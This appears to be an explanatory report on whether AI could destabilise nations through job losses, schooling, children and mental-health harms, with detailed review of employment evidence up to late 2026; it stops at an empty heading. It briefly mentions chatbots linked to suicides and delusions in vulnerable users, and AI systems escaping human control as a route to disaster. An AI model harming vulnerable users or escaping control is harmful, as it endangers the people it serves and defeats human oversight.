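# AI's effects on jobs, education, children and mental health as causes of national instability

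## What is the claim, and what would count as national instability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) came into everyday use with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. People now use chatbots to write, study, look things up and talk about their troubles, and firms use "agents", built on the same kind of model, to carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Much of the research on the dangers of AI concerns attacks using it or systems that escape human control. A smaller group of writers worries about ordinary use. Taken together, their arguments amount to the claim that AI could disrupt employment, schooling, child-rearing and the mental health of vulnerable adults within the same few years, and that a country that could cope with any one of these disruptions might fail to cope with all four.

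A shock here is a change so large and fast that people and institutions cannot adjust to it in their usual ways. When a trade shrinks over thirty years, older workers retire and young people train for something else, but those adjustments are too slow if it shrinks as much in three. At work, the feared shock is displacement, the loss of existing jobs or of openings that would have existed, because AI does the work. In schools, it is the loss of skills through cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. Younger children may grow up with AI toys and AI companions (chatbots that serve as a friend, partner or confidant) while they are still learning how to deal with people. Among adults, the worry is that heavy chatbot use could push vulnerable people towards suicide or into chatbot-associated delusions, which are false fixed beliefs that form or worsen during such use. The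 press often calls these "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis.

In its strongest form, the argument is that faster AI progress makes all four shocks more likely at the same time, so they would tend to arrive together. They would also affect the same people. A laid-off parent, a teenager who never learned to write an essay and an uncle who talks to a chatbot all night may live in the same household, and they depend on the same schools, clinics and public budgets. The argument doesn't require any of the shocks to be catastrophic or anyone to intend harm.

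The argument depends on five claims: the shocks are large, they come soon, they coincide, together they exceed society's absorptive capacity, and instability follows. Absorptive capacity is the ability of households, services and governments to take a shock without lasting breakdown. Shocks that are each well within that capacity could still exceed it together, either because their effects add up or because they compound, meaning that the joint effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones. The conclusion fails if any of the five claims is false, but a lesser worry may remain, since large shocks that came one at a time over several decades would still hurt a great many people.

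If each of the argument's five links has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is about 8 per cent. Estimating each link's chance without assuming that the earlier ones hold, and then multiplying the five, would probably give too low a figure, because a single cause, very rapid AI progress, would make the shocks larger, earlier and closer together.

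Estimates of the employment shock often start from exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explains why using the history of farming. When machines do 90 per cent of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining tenth, and so produce ten times as much. Whether jobs disappear depends on demand. Employment stays the same if customers buy ten times as much, but seven in ten jobs disappear if they buy only three times as much. Displaced farm workers eventually moved to factories and later to offices, but Amodei thinks a similar recovery is unlikely this time because he expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well.

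When each shock arrives depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use in firms, schools and homes. A model that can do an accountant's work displaces no accountants until firms have bought it, learned to trust it and reorganised around it, but a fourteen-year-old can start using a chatbot for homework immediately. The four shocks could therefore arrive at quite different times even though they share a cause, so whether they coincide is a separate link in the argument that needs to be checked.

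### Three grades of instability

"National instability" can mean anything from a decade of angry politics to the collapse of a state, and evidence for one end of that range may not be evidence for the other.

Grade 1 is lasting discontent and polarisation. Britain experienced this after voters narrowly chose to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. Two prime ministers resigned within three years, the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019, and people sorted themselves into Leavers and Remainers. The courts, the tax office and the electoral system carried on as before.

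Grade 2 covers riots and political violence. France reached it in late 2018, when the "yellow vest" protests, which began over a planned rise in fuel tax, turned violent. Crowds fought the police and burned cars in central Paris. The government gave up the tax rise but was still able to govern.

Grade 3 is a state that cannot govern, or a regime that breaks down. Albania reached this grade in early 1997, after the failure of pyramid schemes in which roughly two-thirds of the population had put money. Crowds looted army depots, the government lost control of much of the south, and about 2,000 people died before an Italian-led force helped to restore order. The case shows that a sudden loss of household wealth can bring down a state within months, without an invasion or coup. But Albania was a weak state only a few years out of communist rule, so it is a doubtful guide to what a comparable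 loss would do in Germany or Japan.

The evidence needed depends on which grade is claimed. Many rich democracies were at grade 1 long before ChatGPT, so an angry and divided public supports the claim only if AI has made the anger or division worse. Anyone who predicts grade 3 is predicting something that has hardly ever happened in a rich, long-established democracy since 1945. The nearest case is perhaps the fall of the French Fourth Republic in 1958.

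### Who argues what

The American conservative Brad Littlejohn comes closest to making the whole claim, in a 2025 essay that compares AI with Covid-19. He recalls that early in 2020 sober analysts already suspected that the virus killed fewer than one in a hundred of those it infected. He feared it anyway, because he thought the real threat was to the "body politic". Covid was dangerous chiefly to people with pre-existing conditions, and he reasoned that it would be dangerous to societies with such conditions too. He found several in his own: media that few people trusted, deep polarisation, loneliness, and a habit of avoiding anything painful.

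Two discussion dinners prompted the comparison. Littlejohn reports that the designated optimists there conceded most of what worried him. They accepted that AI would put many people out of work fairly soon, including recent graduates hoping for elite careers, the group he considers most likely to cause political instability. They also accepted that consumer products would further damage people's grip on reality, especially children's, and that a skilled few would pull far ahead of everyone else. Littlejohn adds the spread of AI-written coursework in universities and a wider loss of trust, as teachers suspect their students and employers suspect their applicants. He stresses that none of this depends on future inventions.

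Littlejohn offers an analogy and some dinner-table concessions, but no measurements. The analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. Covid closed schools, offices and borders almost overnight, yet rich states went on collecting taxes, paying pensions and holding elections, and most had grade 1 instability with some episodes of grade 2. The point about a country's prior condition does hold up. The same loss of jobs could pass quietly in one country and cause riots in another, so the size of a shock alone can never determine whether it causes instability.

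In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many problems, each short of catastrophic, that add up. He considers this more likely than any one of the familiar routes to disaster alone, such as engineered pandemics, AI systems that escape control or the capture of power by a few people. He compares this to the First World War, in which structural tensions and one trigger produced four years of global fighting that no party intended. In his illustration, people blame AI for heavy job losses, public opinion turns against it, and data centre construction slows. Computing power runs short and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government withdraws new models from general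 use, and the United States and China fall into a secret arms race that tempts one of them to strike first.

Of the four shocks, only job loss appears in that chain, which also depends on a terrorist attack and a superpower rivalry. Barak is also an optimist, and part of his reasoning counts against the claim. He argues that as long as democracy survives, economic pain for most voters would force governments to act, and that any AI powerful enough to cause such pain would also bring the growth to pay for relief. He is less sure that governments would act quickly. They reacted quickly to Covid but slowly to climate change, and he suspects that AI may be diffuse, contested and "gradual until it is not", more like climate change than Covid.

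Amodei covers two of the shocks, jobs and mental health. Economic disruption is one of his five categories of risk, and under it he repeats his forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Another category, "indirect effects", includes AI psychosis, suicides and romances with chatbots, which he treats as early hints of how AI might change human life for the worse. He doesn't discuss schooling or child-rearing under either category. He raises unrest only near the end, where he fears that governments would have to deal with every other danger from AI amid public anger "and perhaps even civil unrest". He therefore sees instability partly as a cause of further trouble.

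His forecast is about the future, and he agrees that AI is probably not displacing jobs yet. Nick Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect on the American labour market in July 2026.

Investors and economists have since issued their own warnings. In August 2026 Nir Bar Dea and Greg Jensen, the chief executive and co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, published a paper with two colleagues. According to the summary on Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* page, they called for immediate policy action against "widespread societal disruption and catastrophic safety accidents". They argue that once AI is deeply embedded in business and society, its disruptive effects will be much harder to address. They propose a 35 per cent tax on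 AI use, which they estimate could raise as much as $600 billion by 2030, as Hedgeweek reported in *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* (2026). The money would buy shares in leading AI companies for ordinary citizens. The firm also wants closer supervision of any company that controls more than about 5 per cent of American or global AI computing capacity.

The social side of this programme concerns lost work and concentrated ownership. Even on work, Jensen's *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market* described employment as relatively balanced and displacement as one of the most plausible "downside risks". This is how an investor thinks about risk, where a bad outcome can justify precautions even if it isn't the most likely one.

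More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, took a similar position in July 2026 when they signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They said that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The statement is four sentences long, as ABC News noted in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and it lists both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards as possibilities. The signatories' number and standing make the possibility of displacement hard to dismiss, but don't turn it into a forecast.

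| Who | Which of the four shocks | Horizon | Outcome feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littlejohn | Jobs, schooling, children; adult mental health in passing | Soon, no date | A civilisational crisis |
| Barak | Jobs | Roughly 2030 to 2040 | Many possible; war in his example |
| Amodei | Jobs, adult mental health | One to five years for entry-level office jobs | Public anger, perhaps civil unrest |
| Bridgewater | Jobs | No date | Widespread societal disruption |
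| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Jobs | Ten years | Large-scale job displacement |

Everyone in the table includes jobs, but only Littlejohn gives substantial attention to schools and children. None of them works out how all four shocks would affect one another. The full claim therefore combines arguments from different people, and the prestige of those who make the employment argument should not count as support for the other parts.

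### How the claim differs from gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a related theory that is easy to confuse with this one. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plot by the machines. On this account, these systems serve human wants partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also always needed human labour and thought to run, which has kept them from straying too far from what people need. AI could remove this dependence on people and thereby weaken their ability to steer. For instance, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to care about citizens whose work it no longer taxes. Pressure in one system also spreads to the others, since companies that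 gain from replacing workers can spend their wealth on shaping laws and opinion.

The theories of national instability and disempowerment both begin with displacement. National instability is a crisis that happens within a few years, is visible to everyone, and may be followed by recovery. It doesn't require losing control to AI. Disempowerment can be slow and comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy booms and people live well on dividends or state payments while deciding less and less. Such a country might have no riots. Kulveit and colleagues also observe that past regimes eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, because they still depended on people. On that view, an uprising is a sign that people still have some influence, and it would be worse if their anger had no effect.

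Some versions of the slow theory are closer to the combined claim. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. This is close to Littlejohn's idea of pre-existing conditions, although the end point there is a loss of control. A recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of the gradual scenarios. The national claim depends only partly on this assumption. Students and lonely adults already have the products that could harm them, but job losses on the scale Amodei expects would require AI to keep improving, or at least to spread much further through firms.

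### What different kinds of evidence can show

Suppose that students who use chatbots heavily get worse marks. Chatbots may lower marks, weak students may rely more on chatbots, or trouble at home may cause both, and the correlation alone cannot show which. In a randomised trial, researchers decide at random which students get the chatbot. With enough students, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a gap in marks too large to be chance must come from the chatbot. But most trials last weeks, follow volunteers and test one product, so their results may not apply more widely. In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who is exposed. For example, Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in April 2023 while neighbouring countries kept it. Researchers can compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere, if Italy would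 otherwise have followed the same trend as its neighbours. Trials can provide a good deal of evidence about schooling and some about mental health. Nobody can randomly assign countries to mass unemployment, so evidence on whether shocks cause unrest has to come from natural experiments and correlations from past upheavals, none of which involved all four shocks at once.

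## How many jobs has AI displaced so far?

Nobody has a trustworthy count of the jobs lost to AI, even though displacement is the best documented of the four shocks because payroll companies, tax offices and statistical agencies track who works where each month. Economists can add up the layoffs that companies blame on AI, or compare workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to it. By early December 2026, neither method had found mass displacement. The comparisons do show that young Americans are having growing trouble getting into exposed occupations, but economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

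### What American payrolls show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payrolls of American firms employing more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time employees at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month. Because the set is fixed, firms that join or leave ADP don't show up in the data as hiring or firing. The three Stanford economists first released the paper in August 2025 and published a heavily revised version a year later.

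Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by exposure using ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who scored the separate tasks in each job. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. These ratings measure feasible use. To measure actual use, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's index of conversations with its model Claude, which separates "automative" use, where Claude does a task in the worker's place, from "augmentative" use, where it helps the worker do it. They then sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

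Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose about 6 per cent in the whole sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. That is a mild slowdown at most, and the paper's first conclusion is that payrolls show no sign of economy-wide displacement.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, eleven months earlier. Employment of 35 to 49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

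The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. After 2022, workers of all ages left their jobs less often, whether they quit or were dismissed. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in occupations exposed to AI as elsewhere. If firms had fired large numbers of young workers in exposed occupations, departures there would have risen relative to other occupations.

How people use AI in an occupation also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared automative, augmentative and overall use in a single regression, a statistical method for separating overlapping influences. Only automative use was associated with a clear fall in employment among young workers, of about 10 per cent for each standard deviation (a measure of the spread between occupations). Augmentative use was associated with small gains for workers over 40. One plausible reason for the age difference is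 that language models are good at what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what new graduates can offer, and worse at what people learn on the job. Trends in base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations, though ADP's salary figures leave out bonuses, shares and overtime.

### Why the gap is not a count of lost jobs

The 19 per cent is the gap between the change in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations and the change in other occupations, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. About 57 per cent of the sample's 22 to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. For every 100 young workers employed then, the number in exposed jobs had fallen from 57 to about 51 by June 2026, while the number in other jobs had risen from 43 to about 47. Total employment in the age group therefore fell by about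 2 per cent.

The two figures can differ so much because anyone who switches groups counts twice. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a paramedic makes the exposed group one person smaller than it would otherwise have been, and the other group one person larger. If everyone who was turned away from exposed work found a job elsewhere, a large gap could open between the groups without any loss of total employment, though many of those people might be in jobs they wanted less.

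The comparison could also understate the damage. Every older age group in the sample grew, by as much as 11 per cent among 35 to 40-year-olds, so a group that shrank by 2 per cent fell behind all of them. If AI had also reduced hiring in the less exposed occupations, both groups would have shrunk, and the gap between them would not have included that loss.

### How much of the gap is AI's doing?

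Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was already following an unusual pattern before ChatGPT existed. These occupations did well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by late 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, which a return to normal cannot explain. But LinkedIn profiles show that people who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and chatbots cannot have started this shortfall because it opened before late 2022.

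Other differences between occupations could produce the same pattern. The table shows the change in employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for some of these differences. The ranges are based on their standard errors.

| What the estimate allows for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 | 95 per cent range |
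|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Scope for working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three together | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for interest rates does not change the estimate, and allowing for remote work changes it little, although Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for a good deal more. Allowing for education halves the estimate, from 18 to 9. If having many graduates is simply what makes an occupation's work easy for AI, this adjustment removes part of the effect being measured, and 18 is the better figure. But 9 is better if graduates have had problems unrelated to AI, such as schooling damaged by the pandemic. The data cannot show which is right, because hardly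 any occupations combine low exposure to AI with many graduates.

The gap also shrinks in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The white-collar pattern is therefore probably real, but it is not a reliable guide to the whole economy.

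Some details point towards AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 per cent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. It is also hard to see why education or remote work would hurt young people specifically where AI automates tasks. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the summary that accompanied the revision, describes the findings as patterns rather than estimates of AI's effect. It also discloses that the three economists' former headline estimates, which allowed for overall changes in each firm's hiring, have become more sensitive to technical choices, though they still point the same way.

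### Denmark: following the firms that adopted chatbots

Exposure ratings don't measure whether a particular firm uses AI, so for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed people in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and customer support staff. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Because Statistics Denmark can match each respondent to official records, the economists could compare the same people's monthly earnings and hours before and after ChatGPT's release.

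Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that chatbot users earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT and 43,000 two years later, while similar non-users went from 38,000 to 40,900. Users already earned more before ChatGPT, so the method compares how much each group's pay rose. Users gained 3,000 kroner and non-users gained 2,900, so only the 100 kroner difference is attributed to chatbots. This assumes that both groups' pay would have risen equally without chatbots.

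The Danish estimates of chatbots' effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings. But about 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw faster pay growth, but they were too few to affect average pay.

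Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark as it did in the United States, but Danish firms that encouraged chatbot use had cut their young staff no more than firms that did not. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation of the American decline, which is that companies that buy AI stop hiring junior workers.

The Danish study does not rule out job losses from AI. Around 40 per cent of workers at the firms without any chatbot policy had used chatbots at work, which makes the comparison with other firms less clear. A firm might also hire less because it expects AI to do the work later, or lose business to a rival that already uses AI. The study's method would not attribute the lost jobs to AI in either case. Its records also end in December 2024, before firms made much use of AI agents.

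### National surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for displacement in the mix of occupations across the American workforce. Brookings explained when the first results came out in 2025 that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the jobs at greatest risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. Change in the mix is usually measured as the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10 to 8 per cent of workers and carers rose from 10 to 12 per cent, that share would be 2 per cent. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between shifts in the mix and AI's arrival, and no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

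In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic introduced a measure called "observed exposure", which counts a task only if people already use Claude for it at work. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to assistance. Computer programmers score highest, with AI covering 75 per cent of their tasks, followed by customer service representatives. Three in ten workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. The researchers compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with that among workers who score zero, and found no clear change in the difference since ChatGPT's release. They could have detected a rise of about one percentage point, so they would have clearly seen a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2007–2009 recession, which would raise unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 per cent.

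Anthropic's economists found that 22 to 25-year-olds had become 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI than in 2022. The result is barely statistically significant, and older workers show no such decline. Anthropic sells AI, but its economists' findings resemble those of researchers who don't.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a labour-aligned think tank in Washington, makes the strongest argument that AI is not responsible for rising unemployment among young graduates. It compares graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who have no degree. The graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI, scoring 1.00 on a scale where the average occupation scores zero, while the non-graduates' jobs score −0.61. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years, which suggests a general shortage of openings. If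 AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more among graduates.

That argument doesn't rule out an effect from AI. AI may have hurt graduates while something else hurt non-graduates, or graduates who couldn't get office jobs may have taken jobs that non-graduates would otherwise have had. The institute also reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in broad occupational groups that have grown since 2023, but growth in a group's total employment can hide a fall among its youngest workers, as it does in ADP's payroll data.

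*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. If AI were about to push new graduates into unemployment, that summer was a likely time to see it. The official rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have stopped looking or not yet started. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no statistically significant increase in 2026.

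### How these findings can all be true

Most of the apparent conflict comes from researchers measuring different things. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them started out in the more exposed occupations. An 11 per cent fall in that group's employment removes at most about 0.6 per cent of total employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). Ordinary shifts in the occupational mix of the whole workforce are larger than this, so they would hide it.

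The monthly government survey used in most of the unemployment studies is also small. Brookings points out that this limits what researchers can say about narrow age groups at different levels of exposure to AI, while ADP's records cover millions of people. Finding no effect in the survey rules out a large change in graduate unemployment, but not a moderate decline in a few entry-level occupations.

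Employment in an occupation can fall without anybody becoming unemployed, since people who aren't hired into it may work elsewhere or stay at university. And the Danish comparison tests whether a firm's own chatbots changed its staffing by the end of 2024, while the American gap reflects everything that has happened to exposed occupations up to mid-2026.

Researchers still disagree about why employment is weak among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is a likely contributor, while the Economic Policy Institute thinks a general hiring slump explains the weakness. Both could be partly right. The evidence is consistent with a slump that has hurt all young workers and that AI has made worse in some white-collar occupations, though nobody has yet established by how much.

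### Layoffs blamed on AI

Hiring in the United States is weak, but recent job figures do not fit mass displacement. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026 and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That loss is well within the survey's margin of error, which exceeds 100,000. In October employers had added 165,000 jobs, and the government raised its figures for August and September, as PBS News reported in *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

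*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. The total averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman sees the damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology. It also counts 319,000 new construction jobs from building data centres, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The construction jobs don't undo the harm of the layoffs, because few laid-off graphic designers become electricians.

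A company's stated reason for a layoff is poor evidence of its cause. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) explains that investors long rewarded job cuts that came with a strategic restructuring, and adopting AI sounds better than having hired too many people. By late 2025 investors had begun to punish such announcements as well, which weakens the motive to cite AI. Other firms cut staff to pay for AI equipment, not because software had taken over the work. A list of AI-linked layoffs by Reuters, carried by Allwork.Space (2026), includes the Polish media group Agora, which planned to lay off up to 166 people. An outsider cannot tell how many of those jobs software took over and how many would have been cut anyway.

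The count can also be too low. A company that fears bad publicity may leave AI out of its announcement, and one that never fills a vacancy makes no announcement at all. Goldman's economists have therefore also estimated net job losses, which they put at 5,000 to 10,000 a month in the most exposed American industries during 2025. That comes to between 60,000 and 120,000 over the year, or less than 0.1 per cent of all American jobs. In November 2026 the bank still saw a "low-hire, low-fire" market. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank regards the wave of AI layoffs as delayed.

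Displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find another job, and those aged 35 and over fare worst, according to the Goldman research described by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. This is compatible with the steady employment of older workers in the ADP data. Few older workers lose their jobs, but those who do have to look for new ones while employers are doing little hiring.

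### Call centres

Displacement should appear early in customer service, which is near the top of every AI exposure ranking and employs millions of people in poorer countries. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the people who leave call centre jobs move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

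Growth in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seems to contradict this. The country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their trade association, cited in the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). But that figure also covers firms that do accounting, medical records and other back-office work. The Philippines could also gain staff even as the world market shrank, if Western companies closed expensive call centres at home and sent the remaining calls there. The trade association also has an incentive to present its industry as healthy.

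A fall of about 5 per cent in nearly three years is smaller than many people expected for an occupation that AI suits so well. It followed more than ten years of growth, so the loss relative to the old trend is larger than 5 per cent.

### The people who were never hired

A firm with 1,000 employees, of whom 150 leave in a normal year, can shrink by 5 per cent without laying anyone off if it replaces only 100 of them. A layoff produces a notice, a claim for unemployment benefit and often a newspaper story, but when a firm decides not to advertise a post, the person who would have got it never finds out. Official statistics also miss much of this. Unemployed people report their last occupation, which those who have never had a job don't have. People who give up looking for work and return to university aren't counted as unemployed.

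The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million estimate is by far the largest in the debate and the least clearly linked to AI. Firms hired huge numbers of office staff during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so employment might have dropped below the 2005–2019 trend even without AI.

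Missing a first job can lower earnings for years. Among Americans who graduated between 1974 and 2011, a large recession at graduation cut first-year earnings by roughly 10 per cent, partly because some graduates could not find full-time work and hourly pay was about 4 per cent lower. Most of the loss faded within seven years. Canadian men who left college in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less and took around ten years to catch up, largely by moving to better-paying employers.

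The early figures for graduates in AI-exposed subjects are on a similar scale. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates used to enter, then tracked how later graduates fared once language models spread. According to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed majors and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. As with the payroll data, something other than AI may account for part of this.

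Graduates in well-paid subjects have usually lost less in recessions than other graduates. Exposure to AI is highest in these fields, including computing, so this time the loss may fall on people who had good reason to expect a secure start. Earlier cohorts caught up because firms began hiring again and graduates could move to better employers. If AI permanently takes over the work that junior staff used to learn from, today's graduates may have fewer such employers to move to.

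## How fast could job losses come?

AI's effects on employment were small up to 2026 but could still be large by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the small effects so far: AI may never change the labour market much, or the United States may be at the very beginning of a drastic change. Which is right depends on the steps by which AI leads to unemployment, and a delay at any step delays those after it. AI must be able to do the work, and firms must adopt it and reorganise jobs around it. Customers may buy more as prices fall, which would save some jobs, and people who still lose their jobs must look for others.

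### What AI can do

In October 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested whether AI agents could complete paid work from start to finish (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They gathered 240 projects that professionals, most of them freelancers on Upwork, had already completed, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was 29 hours and $633. Each agent received the brief and the files, and three evaluators compared its work with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which most evaluators thought a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

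The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Evaluators found that almost half of the agents' work was of poor quality and more than a third was incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

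That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, though better equipment explains some of it. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent in its mid-2026 tests up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts. The models of 2025 might have scored higher with the same help. Any business can provide that help, however, so the gain still matters for forecasting.

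A score of 41 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs, or even of remote jobs, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and anything that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. They left out back-end software and work whose success takes months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project also comes with a complete brief, whereas in many offices the hard part is finding out what the boss or the customer wants.

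Tests on salaried work suggest that AI models can help with most tasks but still need people to finish them. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. None of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

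Freelancers are more exposed, because a client can try the AI first. In a hypothetical example, an attempt costs $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend on a project, and checking the result costs another $25. If the attempt fails, the client hires a freelancer for $633, the average price. With a 41.3 per cent success rate, the client pays about $547 on average (150 + 25 + 0.587 × 633). The client saves only 14 per cent, but freelancers lose 41 per cent of the work. Cheaper models would raise the saving, but the example shows that AI can displace people well before it makes projects much cheaper.

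### How many firms and workers use it

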